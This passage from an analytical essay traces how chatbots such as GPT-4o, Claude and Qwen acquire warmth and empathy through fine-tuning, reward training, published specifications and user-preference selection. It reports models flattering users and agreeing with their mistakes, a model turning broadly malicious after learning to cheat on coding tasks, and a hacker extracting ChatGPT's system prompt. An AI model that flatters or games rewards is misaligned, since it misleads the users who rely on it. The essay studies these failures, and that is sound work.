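For GPT-4o, however, the cold training was gentler than the warm training. It was less stable, so the researchers set its learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to less than half of the warm model's. Gentler training might do less damage whatever the tone. The researchers used identical settings for the warm and cold versions of Qwen and Llama, which avoids this problem. They also acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth. Some of the benefit of cold training may come from directness, because a direct reply states a correction plainly.

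The researchers also put the warmth instructions in the system prompts of the three original models. Accuracy fell again, but usually by less than after fine-tuning and less consistently across models and tasks. When users stated wrong beliefs, the losses reached 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. A business that asks for warmth in its system prompt might therefore lose some accuracy too.

### Where the inaccuracy came from

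In these experiments, the researchers specified warmth as a behaviour and built a dataset to produce it. The loss of accuracy was a by-product, since the instructions for the rewrites explicitly required the facts to stay the same.

Ibrahim and colleagues had expected a result like this because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others. They hypothesised that the two habits occur together in human writing, and that training a model towards one would also strengthen the other. This is close to what the persona selection model predicts. If kind characters in human text tend to tell white lies, a model that learns to play a kinder character may tell more of them. The result supports that idea better than the insecure-code experiments do, because the researchers predicted it in advance.

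Pretraining is only one possible source of the link between warmth and error. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that human raters reward warmth over correctness during preference training, and all five models were already assistants when the experiment began. The link could therefore have come from human writing, from raters or from both. Fine-tuning a base model on the same warm and cold replies would help to separate these explanations. If a warm version with no earlier preference training also started agreeing that the Earth is flat, raters would not be needed to explain it. (The training replies came from ChatGPT and GPT-4o, so they could still carry some influence from earlier raters.)

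Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated endorsing replies about as highly in a flat tone as in a friendly one, so people can respond to tone and agreement separately. Fine-tuning doesn't appear to separate the two by default. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm will make it less accurate, and they suggest training on replies that disagree warmly, such as those of skilled therapists.

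The warm and cold versions show that a few thousand replies can move a finished assistant's manner in either direction. Soligo and colleagues needed only 280 pairs of replies to make Gemma calmer. But the ease of changing a model's manner doesn't show how the original models acquired their warmth. Adding warmth to Llama shows that this kind of training is sufficient to produce it, but Meta may have produced the warmth already present in some other way.

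The test questions also resemble only some real conversations. Each was a single message with a verifiable answer, and few resembled "Will everything be all right?", which has no such answer. Many combined a factual question with a personal disclosure. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that such messages may be rare in practice, which would make the experiment overstate the risk. But they trained their models on general conversations, while a companion app might train on far more emotional ones and do more damage.

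### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Training on warm rewrites teaches a model how a kind reply sounds. A developer can instead reward the model for improving someone's mood, so that it learns which replies work. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, used this approach with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 assistant.

A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, played a user with a personality, a problem, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply from Qwen, the simulated user reasoned about how the reply had made it feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The conversation lasted at most ten turns, and the reward was

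r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the emotion score at the end. No human rated the replies during training. The instructions also told Qwen that it was good at making its friend feel better, so both the prompt and the reward specified emotional support.

On a test with similar simulated users, the best version of Qwen, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply, scored 79.2 out of 100, up from 13.3. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Versions that didn't write out their reasoning tended to settle into stock phrases such as "You're not alone".

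Praise and what the researchers call deep empathy both became more common during training, with deep empathy rising more than eightfold in the best version. This category includes restating the user's problem and recognising a hidden intention, but also agreeing with the user through self-disclosure and telling a story from the supporter's own life, which a chatbot would have to invent. The reward does not measure whether praise is deserved or a comforting statement is true, so it would favour flattery wherever the simulated user enjoyed it. Wang and colleagues found little change in performance on mathematics, programming and instruction-following, but the warm models in the *Nature* study also did well on standard tests while agreeing with users' mistakes.

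The simulated user's character affected what Qwen learned. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with a more reserved user, who accepted 33.1% of the model's support strategies instead of 52.4%. A user who is hard to please gives a weak model little reward to learn from. After this training, the best version scored 66.4 on the original test, while the version without written reasoning scored only 19.8, barely above its starting score.

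Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reward because they think Qwen's earlier training contained minimal empathetic signal. That seems too strong, since Alibaba had already trained this Qwen model as a general assistant, and in the template study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, people rated supportive replies from a Qwen 2.5 model (possibly a larger one) as more empathetic than human replies. The low starting score of 13.3 may mean that Qwen could already produce empathic language but failed to satisfy this simulated user over several turns.

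### Rewards that change during a conversation

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, published in September, argue that what counts as good support changes as a conversation goes on. Someone may want reassurance at first, then understanding, and later practical help. Their method, CARE, writes a new marking scheme at every turn. The scheme covers affective empathy (recognising and validating feelings), cognitive empathy (understanding and clarifying the situation) and proactive empathy (helping the person move forward). The reward is

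r = Σ w_d × (average score on the criteria for d)

where d stands for each kind of empathy in turn and the weights w_d add up to 1.

In an invented example, a comforting reply to the student scores 0.9 for affective empathy, 0.5 for cognitive and 0.2 for proactive. A practical reply about the retake scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Early in the conversation, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the comforting reply has a weighted total of 0.71 and the practical one 0.51. Once the student asks what to do next, the weights might change to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the comforting reply's total falls to 0.43 and the practical one's rises to 0.71.

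One language model writes these marking schemes and another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, applies them. Annotators compared replies from several strong chatbots, and Huang and colleagues used about 2,800 of the resulting preferences to train the first model. Before this training, the model gave most weight to cognitive empathy throughout a conversation. Afterwards it favoured affective empathy until around the eighth turn, when cognitive empathy overtook it. This suggests that people prefer a chatbot to attend to their feelings before analysing their problem, though the annotators could only choose among replies that chatbots had written.

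Huang and colleagues trained the same small Qwen assistant as Wang and colleagues. Three AI judges scored the untrained model, the RLVER version and a version trained with RLVER's procedure but CARE's reward. SentientBench uses conversations with simulated users, as RLVER's training did, while EQBench3 uses role-play and transcript analysis.

| Test and judge | Original Qwen | RLVER | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
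| SentientBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 91.4 |
| SentientBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 98.9 |
| SentientBench, GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 96.5 |
| EQBench3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 44.2 | 55.9 |
| EQBench3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 44.0 | 59.6 |
| EQBench3, GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 37.7 |

RLVER's large gains almost disappear on EQBench3, so much of what it learned may be how to please a simulated user. CARE improved on both tests according to every judge, but much less on EQBench3. DeepSeek and Gemini gave the original Qwen less than 10 on SentientBench, while GPT-5.5 gave it 32, so whether the improvement is sixfold or twofold depends partly on the judge.

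Fifteen people with backgrounds related to psychology also chose the best of three replies without knowing which model had written each. They chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% and that of MICA, another method for training supportive conversation, 23.9%. This supports CARE, but people chose MICA and RLVER about equally often, whereas the AI judges had scored MICA 17 to 32 points higher than RLVER on SentientBench. The original Qwen was not among the options, so the human results can't show how much the training improved on an ordinary assistant.

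Training also changed the kind of support the model offered. CARE gave less advice and paraphrased less than RLVER, but it did more reappraisal, which means suggesting a different way to see the situation. Reappraisal can include reassurance, but Huang and colleagues don't report how much of the increase was reassurance or whether it was justified.

### Copying a larger model's sympathy

In *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer empathy from large models to models small enough to run on a phone. They began with 2,000 situations from EmpatheticDialogues, which Lee and colleagues also used to test GPT-3. Each situation had one reply by a person and four by language models, and human annotators had rated every reply for empathy from 1 to 3.

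The small models first learned to imitate highly rated replies, then went through DPO on pairs in which a language model's reply had scored 3 and a person's had scored lower. In one example, someone's takeaway has fallen through the bottom of its bag. The person's reply, which begins "NOT THE TACOS!!!!", scored 1, while GPT-4's, which begins "I'm really sorry to hear about your tacos", scored 3. Pairs like this train a model to sympathise like a chatbot instead of in one recognisably human way.

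The researchers got better results by asking GPT-4o to rewrite replies to be more empathetic, using definitions of cognitive, affective and compassionate empathy. In one variation GPT-4o also wrote the initial replies, and the training favoured its rewrites over them. No person rated any of those replies. The researchers specified empathy as a goal, but GPT-4o determined most of the details of what counted as an improvement.

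GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether the trained model or its starting version was more empathetic. The best version of Llama won 92.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and 99.2% of those judged by Gemini. A weaker version won 64.8% and 98.0%, respectively. Gemini also rated the best small models above GPT-4o, their teacher model. Training may have strengthened a style that Gemini rates highly. Xie and colleagues describe human evaluation as an essential next step.

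The paper calls the starting versions of Llama and Mistral "base" models but doesn't specify whether they had only been pretrained. If they had, part of the improvement could come from learning to answer a person at all, instead of continuing the person's text. If they were already assistants, the same win rates would be more impressive.

### Small models and PTSD

Human raters judged empathy training much less favourably in *The Pursuit of Empathy* (BN, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), which concerned people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote supportive replies for 10,000 short synthetic exchanges, and a clinical psychologist reviewed them for realism and sensitivity. The researchers fine-tuned eight small models on 6,000 of the exchanges, teaching them to recognise an emotion, treat distress as normal and offer support.

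The 116 raters read single replies to six messages, such as one from a person embarrassed by a panic attack in a grocery store, and scored each reply for empathy from 1 to 5. BN and colleagues compared the average scores of the untuned and fine-tuned versions of each model on each message. The untuned versions scored higher in 26 comparisons and the fine-tuned versions in 22. If each comparison were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about two times in three, so the result shows no clear effect. The abstract's claim that fine-tuning generally improves perceived empathy is stronger than these results support.

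By automatic measures, fine-tuning made all eight models' replies slightly more like Claude's, but raters did not reliably find them more empathetic. BN and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples may have taught some models to overuse affirmation. Results also varied by message. Untuned models won seven of eight comparisons for a message from a person who felt they were reliving abuse, while fine-tuned models won five of eight for one from a person with depression.

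The equal results before and after fine-tuning could mean that the untuned models already had the ability, or that the training failed to teach it. Claude's replies beat the small models' in 72 of 96 comparisons, so there was room for improvement. The fine-tuning may have been too weak, or the models too small, to close that gap.

Even if the ability was present, it could have come from earlier assistant training. BN and colleagues label only one of the eight models, Phi-3.5-mini, as instruction-tuned, and don't say whether most of the others were. Some replies from two of the Qwen models began as if in the middle of a sentence, with words such as "introverted guy like you". Either a base model or an assistant given the message without its usual chat markers might write that way. At least one untuned model mentioned PTSD to the person who had described only a panic attack, so its prompt probably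 contained more than the message. If that extra text asked for empathy, the untuned models were following an instruction, much as GPT-3 did for Lee and colleagues.

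## What developers write down and build in

Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately made models warmer and published their method. Companies disclose much less about their training, but some say they aim for warmth. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues wrote that Anthropic trains Claude "to respond warmly and empathetically" and to have good character in general. Claude's warmth is therefore at least partly the result of deliberate training.

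The statement is a single sentence with no figures, so it doesn't show how much the training added. If Claude already consoled people readily after pretraining, the training may have changed little. The aim predates the statement, since Anthropic publicly described its character training in 2024.

Developers also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. These descriptions, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, are often far more detailed than anything developers reveal about training.

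### Warmth as a default

OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. When OpenAI released the February 2025 version, it described the model's default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of 27 October, has a section headed "Be warm". It calls for kindness, gentle humour and making users feel heard, and warns against saccharine replies and "therapy speak".

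OpenAI illustrates the section with sample replies that rule out both too little warmth and too much. In one example, a teenager complains about being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late. The approved reply agrees that this feels harsh, mentions that such stories tend to become funny later, and asks what would make the time indoors more bearable. OpenAI rejects a reply that lectures the teenager about consequences and another that mocks the parents and suggests sneaking out of the window. In a second example, someone is dreading Monday, and OpenAI rejects two replies for trying too hard to cheer them up.

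OpenAI gives each principle a level of authority, which determines who can override it.

| Principle in the October 2025 version | Level | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| "Be warm" | Guideline | An instruction, or just the context |
| "Be responsible", which includes an empathetic approach | User | An explicit instruction from the user, the developer or OpenAI |
| "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" | User | The same |
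| "Respect real-world ties" | Root | Nothing said in a conversation or system prompt |

Warmth is the least protected of these. If a user sends terse questions about code, the model may drop the jokes and kindness without being told to, because the user has arguably signalled that they don't want them. Under the same rules, the model should still respond with empathy if that user mentions a death in the family.

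Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can add their own instructions to show empathy. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's system prompt tells the model to use empathetic language when it refuses a refund, and to keep this instruction secret. OpenAI approves a reply that tells the customer about the refund policy without mentioning the instruction about empathy, and counts revealing that instruction as a violation. A customer who reads "I understand how frustrating this must be" therefore can't tell whether the sympathy came from the model's training or from the shop's instructions.

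### Comfort without white lies

In the section on lying, OpenAI rules out even the white lies people tell to make each other feel better. Its example is a user who has cheated on their girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive them. The rejected reply is "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry." The approved one acknowledges the user's guilt and uncertainty, explains that nobody can predict her response, and offers to discuss how people rebuild trust. OpenAI thus asks for empathic language but forbids reassurance that the model has no basis for.

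OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) cites "Do not lie" and "Be warm" as an example of a conflict that the Model Spec should settle openly. The model should be polite without telling white lies that could amount to sycophancy and harm the user's interests.

A section called "Be rationally optimistic" applies the same standard to encouragement. In its example, a user who has practised drawing for a while says they are still bad at faces. OpenAI rejects the reply "I bet you're better than you think", because the model hasn't seen the drawings and the remark doesn't help. The approved reply agrees that faces are hard and suggests exercises. By this standard, a chatbot should not promise the student who failed an exam that everything will be fine, but it could explain how retakes usually work.

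OpenAI accepts reassurance where it is justified. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the approved answer begins "Absolutely!", and OpenAI objects to a reply that turns the question into a discussion of the nation's faults. For the tooth fairy, the approved reply is that some people believe in her and some don't, because a child may be listening. This avoids an outright lie, but it is hard to see how it differs in spirit from the white lies that OpenAI prohibits elsewhere.

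People can also disagree about whether a model has followed written rules like these. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against published specifications, includes a prompt about false hope. The user has drafted a post about failing repeatedly with finals a week away, and asks for a comment that guarantees success if they stay hopeful, with no mention of practical steps. The sample reply tells them that "success is bound to come your way". "Be rationally optimistic" warns against such replies, but the user explicitly asked for one, and the October 2025 version lets users override that principle by asking.

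### Warmth without an inner life

OpenAI also tries to make its models kind without suggesting that they have feelings. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user says they are a bit sad and asks how the model is doing. OpenAI rejects a joke about cosmic rays getting the model down, because the model would be pretending to have feelings. It also rejects a flat statement that the model is a language model without feelings, because that reply is neither natural nor empathetic. In the approved reply, the model says it is "chugging along as always" and turns the conversation back to the user. In a June 2025 essay on relationships between people and AI, Joanne Jang of OpenAI similarly separated warmth from the appearance of an inner life.

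This distinction is hard to maintain. Even "chugging along" suggests someone who has good and bad days. Elsewhere in the same version, OpenAI writes that the assistant "genuinely enjoys" getting closer to the truth. A model trained on both passages would have to show enjoyment of ideas but no sadness.

The strictest rule concerns dependence. Under "Respect real-world ties", the model may not take part in a relationship that undermines a person's capacity or desire for human company. When a user says they are lonely, the model may offer to talk but may not write "I wish I could be right there with you to hold you". When another user considers dropping all their friends, the model in the approved reply warns that this could leave the user lonelier and suggests the user tell the friends how they feel.

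Other parts of the document could work against this rule. OpenAI tells the model not to end a conversation before the user does, and several of the approved replies to unhappy people end with a question or an offer to listen. The company adds that questions should serve the user's goals, not "merely to keep the conversation going", but an outside observer may not be able to tell whether a question was asked out of interest or to hold the user's attention.

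OpenAI now also lets users adjust how warm ChatGPT is. Extra warmth from such a setting is easy to trace, because the user chose it from options the company built. The default still matters, since anyone who doesn't change the setting gets the level of warmth the company chose.

### Products built for emotional connection

In a general assistant, warmth accompanies some other service. In *AIs have 'personalities'*, Triantoro contrasts a customer-service bot that expresses understanding before it issues a refund with companion systems such as Replika and Character.AI, where "that same warmth is a product feature". Emotional connection is the purpose of those companion products, so deliberate design is enough to explain why they are affectionate.

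Developers who deliberately make chatbots empathetic differ in what they engineer. EmpatheticDialogues, a purpose-built dataset, taught models such as Blender to respond to feelings. Microsoft explicitly measured engagement with XiaoIce, a companion chatbot first released in China, by the number of conversational turns in a session. Such a measure can favor kind wording without specifying it.

Suppose one chatbot explains the retake rules to our student in four turns and the student leaves satisfied, while another spends 20 turns discussing the student's feelings and never explains the rules. Measured by turns per session, the second conversation is five times as good. A developer optimizing for this measure would tend to keep whatever prolonged the conversation, which might be sympathy, flattery or attempts to delay goodbyes. The developer would have specified emotional connection, but selecting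 for longer conversations could also make the chatbot possessive without anyone having asked for that.

Triantoro similarly warns that a persona optimised for reassurance may encourage dependency, and that one that seems loving at first can become flattering or manipulative over months of prompts and stored memories. This is a researcher's commentary, not evidence from inside the companies, so it doesn't establish how Replika or Character.AI trained their models.

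OpenAI says its public Model Spec commits it to optimising replies for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". How much this rules out depends on OpenAI's own judgement of which time with ChatGPT benefits the user. A business that builds a companion on OpenAI's models has more freedom. Under the 2025 Model Spec, it could explicitly instruct the model to flatter users, subject to OpenAI's separate usage policies, but it could not authorise a relationship that turned them against human company.

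Developers' choices also differ outside companion products. Triantoro reports that xAI instructs its chatbot, Grok, to be irreverent, that OpenAI tunes ChatGPT to be agreeable, and that human raters at different companies reward different personalities. If a chatbot's manner comes mainly from post-training, Grok should console the failing student less often than Claude does. This would be easy to test, but the test couldn't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the raters.

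### Writing rules or describing a character

Anthropic's main public document about Claude's behaviour is its constitution, a set of principles that guide training. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees OpenAI's document as a collection of rules for action and Anthropic's approach as emphasising character and virtue.

A developer can specify warmth directly with a rule to be warm. If the persona selection model is right, a developer who trains only for good character may also get warmth as a by-product. Marks and colleagues advise developers to ask what kind of character would behave in the way they are training, as well as whether the behaviour is desirable. They also describe Anthropic's constitution as a step towards giving AI systems better role models than HAL 9000 and the Terminator. But Anthropic trains Claude for both warmth and good character, so Claude's warmth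 can't show whether training for good character alone would have produced it.

An Anthropic experiment suggests how the wording of instructions might matter. Claude became broadly malicious after training that taught it to cheat on coding tasks. When the training prompts included explicit requests to cheat, it still learned to cheat but did not become malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child playing a bully in a school play. Because someone had requested the cheating, it was no longer a sign of bad character.

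The same reasoning should apply to kindness, although nobody appears to have tested it. If every training prompt asks for a sympathetic reply, sympathy mainly indicates a character who follows instructions. Sympathy that the model gives unasked is better evidence of a caring character, so rewarding it in training should make the model more widely sympathetic in other conversations. Two companies could then train on identical kind replies and get different results because only one company's prompts asked for kindness.

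### The October 2026 version

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of which is care, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. A model could meet that description without comforting anyone.

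OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the style of a reply should suit each user's preferences, language and culture, and that users' comments and context are the evidence of what they prefer. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and lists kindness, loving humanity and being curious among what OpenAI removed. He thinks this was a mistake, because loving humanity isn't a matter of style, but he considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

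The change could affect the origin of supportive language more than he suggests. A written rule about tone applies to everybody until someone overrides it. If the model instead works out the right tone from how each person reacts, users' preferences partly replace the rule. Someone who responds well to comfort will get more of it, without anyone at OpenAI having decided that this particular person should. Warmth would then be closer to a behaviour selected by users' reactions than one specified by the company, although the company would have specified that the model adapts.

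Adapting to people's preferences also risks sycophancy, since Cheng and colleagues found that people give higher ratings to replies that endorse their actions. OpenAI kept a safeguard against part of this risk, which protects the content of an answer more than its tone. Infobae reports that users can ask the model to adopt a point of view, but the model must not infer that they want one merely from a guess about what they would like to hear.

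If OpenAI's next models turn out just as warm after the revision, that would not necessarily show that they never needed the written guidance. Training data and reward models built under the old guidance may remain in use, and the models may also take time to catch up with the document. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that, by the company's account, current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

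### Whether the document came first

A published aim is good evidence of what a developer wanted on a certain date, but it doesn't show that the aim caused the model's behaviour. Qian and colleagues' raters already found ChatGPT's replies highly empathetic in 2023, a year before the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec appeared. OpenAI may well have had internal guidelines by then, but the public document can't have produced those replies.

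OpenAI says its document partly describes its models and partly sets a target for them, usually zero to three months ahead of their current behaviour. Much of the writing summarises work that teams at the company have already done. If training accidentally teaches a model something that contradicts the document, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the document. A model may therefore be warm because OpenAI asked for warmth in the document, or OpenAI may have asked for it because its models were already warm and people liked them.

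The history of the sycophancy rule shows both problems. The Decoder reported that OpenAI added guidance against flattery to the February 2025 version of its Model Spec in response to criticism of overly agreeable models, so the behaviour came before the rule. The rule also failed to prevent the behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's review of that version, discusses "Don't be sycophantic" as one of its principles, yet in April OpenAI released a flattering ChatGPT update, which it soon withdrew. Since a model could be sycophantic despite the Spec, models could presumably also be warm without the Spec requiring it.

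One of OpenAI's sample replies is to a user whose father died last year and who feels that their friends are tired of hearing about it. In the approved answer, the model says it is sorry, calls the continuing grief natural and acknowledges how isolating this can be. It then suggests a support group, a therapist or a journal, and offers to listen. This is close to the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in most of GPT-4 Turbo's supportive replies. OpenAI's models may have learned the pattern from guidance like this, but models from Meta and Alibaba, whose guidelines OpenAI doesn't write, followed the template at least as often. It is at least as likely that the people who drafted the example already assumed that a kind chatbot sounds like this, or had a chatbot draft it.

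Documents closer to the training itself, such as dated instructions to annotators or the prompts used to generate example replies, would be better evidence. Anthropic's one sentence about Claude is stronger evidence of cause than many pages of OpenAI's document because it describes something the company does to the model.

### The claim about GPT-4.5

In 2025 OpenAI suggested that GPT-4.5 had gained emotional intelligence through larger-scale unsupervised learning, which for a language model essentially means more pretraining. If that is right, a company can make a chatbot better at handling feelings without making that a written aim or training it specifically to do so.

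The timing makes the claim hard to assess. OpenAI had just published its February 2025 guidance, which called for a warm and empathetic default style, and The Decoder asked whether the company would apply it to the forthcoming GPT-4.5. Like OpenAI's other chatbots, GPT-4.5 also went through post-training, so if users found it more understanding than its predecessor, the difference could have come from pretraining, post-training or both.

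Let S(base, post) be the score on some test of empathy for a chatbot with a given base model and a given kind of post-training. The improvement that users see can be split in two:

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, old) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(new, old)]

The first bracket is the gain from the larger base model when post-training stays the same, and the second is the gain from changing the post-training. In a hypothetical case, the old chatbot scores 60 and the new one 80. If the new base model with the old post-training scores 75, pretraining accounts for 15 of the 20 points, but if it scores 62, pretraining accounts for only two. Researchers can get the 60 and the 80 by testing the finished chatbots, but only the developer can produce the score in between. Ideally, researchers would also test the old base model with the new post-training, because a larger model may learn more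 from the same examples of sympathy.

Pretraining and post-training could also improve different skills. A larger base model might get better at recognizing that someone who sends a curt message about an exam is in despair. Post-training might then determine whether the chatbot responds to the despair or only answers the question about the exam. A single test score for "emotional intelligence" would combine these skills, and OpenAI could truthfully credit pretraining with the first skill even if its annotators had taught the second.

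## How ChatGPT's warmth changed in use

Outsiders know more about GPT-4o than about GPT-4.5. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 2025. OpenAI changed the model's manner several times and withdrew one version within days. The company then published two explanations, and employees later described the decisions to reporters.

### What users chose

The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". People who worked on the model told the reporters that early versions trained heavily this way did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on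 the voting site LMArena.

That would be expected if the training mainly improved the model's style, though the employees gave no figures. OpenAI could not always describe what users were choosing. In August 2024 it released an update that users "tend to prefer", according to its *Model Release Notes*, and added that it was still working out how to measure and communicate such differences in behaviour.

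OpenAI also had people whose job was ChatGPT's tone. For their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that a team called Model Behavior had helped turn the chatbot over the years from a "prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend. If so, OpenAI specified some of GPT-4o's warmth before the events of 2025, and users' choices added to it.

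OpenAI was also measuring how often people came back. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, a decision that was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure. OpenAI's spokesperson defended their use by saying that people return to something useful.

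Users may also return for other reasons, such as loneliness. In late 2024, OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but it does make a high return rate an unreliable sign that users are doing well.

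### The April 2025 update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, which reached all users the next day. The company called the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations in its release notes. Users found it absurdly flattering. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI decided on 27 April to withdraw the update.

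OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives the company's explanation for the sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores replies on several weighted signals, including whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose a flattering reply loses two points on the primary signal and gains one on the thumbs signal. Training would then discourage flattery, but it would encourage flattery if the primary signal lost two-thirds of its weight.

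The numbers in that example are invented, because OpenAI published no weights and did not say what the primary signal measured. The update also included new ways of using memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have contributed to the problem. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused.

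Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are also an unusual sample. Many users never rate a reply, and those who do may be especially pleased or annoyed. A thumbs-up also doesn't compare the reply with a more honest alternative, since the user has seen only one reply.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of ChatGPT users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch did not include one for sycophancy, although sycophancy already went against its Model Spec.

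OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more specific concerns. According to a member of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, the team said that this version, known internally as HH, felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

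The two accounts could both be accurate if the discussion on Slack never became a formal test result. They differ on how much OpenAI knew at launch. The company says it overrode a vague unease about tone, while the employees say that people responsible for the tone had already identified the fault. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the model because users in the trial liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

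The trial selected for flattery a second time. Engineers had made many versions of the update and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. Four employees told the Times that HH stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. Even if no reward signal in training had favoured flattery, some versions could have become more flattering as a side effect of the new data or the memory changes, and releasing whichever version brought people back most often would still have favoured them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, so small preferences at each release could have added up.

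The trial users and the people who complained publicly seem to contradict each other, possibly because users' reactions changed over time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change. A compliment that pleases someone at first may grate by the tenth conversation. Alternatively, most users may have kept liking the model while a vocal minority did not. OpenAI has not published the trial results in enough detail to tell.

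### Warmth without the flattery

The faults OpenAI described went beyond a friendly tone and included validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rewarded endorsement much more than warm wording, so training on users' approval could be expected to increase endorsement even if everyone already found ChatGPT warm enough.

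OpenAI's first attempt to fix ChatGPT's flattery kept its warmth. Late on Sunday, 27 April, before restoring the older model, OpenAI changed the system prompt. It didn't publish the text, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted both versions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded that the old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one began "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user". Extracted prompts can contain errors, and the old prompt would explain only part of the flattery, since OpenAI also attributed the problem to training.

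For about a day, many users had the new instructions while the faulty model was still in use, and OpenAI says the instructions removed much of the harm. A few lines of text could therefore correct some of the sycophancy. OpenAI gave no measurements, but presumably enough of the problem remained for it to consider a full return to the older model necessary.

In its first post, OpenAI said that it had designed the default personality to be "supportive" and that qualities like this can have unintended side effects. OpenAI therefore specified supportiveness, but the excess in HH came mostly from selection, by ratings during training and by users' return rates when OpenAI chose which version to release. The post supports calling the excess unintended in the ordinary sense, but not a by-product, because training had rewarded it.

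### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which employees called GG, and described its replies as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was also sycophantic, and that Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying". In *Personality and Persuasion*, on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick had likewise found GPT-4o strikingly more flattering than OpenAI's o3 even before the April update.

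According to the Times, OpenAI restored GG rather than an older version because the older version would have lacked improvements in mathematics, science and coding. These abilities and the flattery came in the same set of parameters, so OpenAI couldn't remove only the flattery by reinstalling an older model. Its staff may not have recognised the sycophancy when they released GG in March. The release notes list better coding and instruction-following, along with "fuzzy" improvements such as understanding what users mean, but don't mention flattery. By the end of April, OpenAI's chief executive had publicly acknowledged the fault, so the company knowingly kept the sycophancy when it restored the same model.

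OpenAI is better described as tolerating a known fault than as wanting it, because it accepted the fault for the sake of other things in the same model. The company began building sycophancy evaluations into its release process and said it would let concerns about personality block a launch, though the fault remained in the default chatbot for more than three months.

### GPT-5 and the complaints that it was cold

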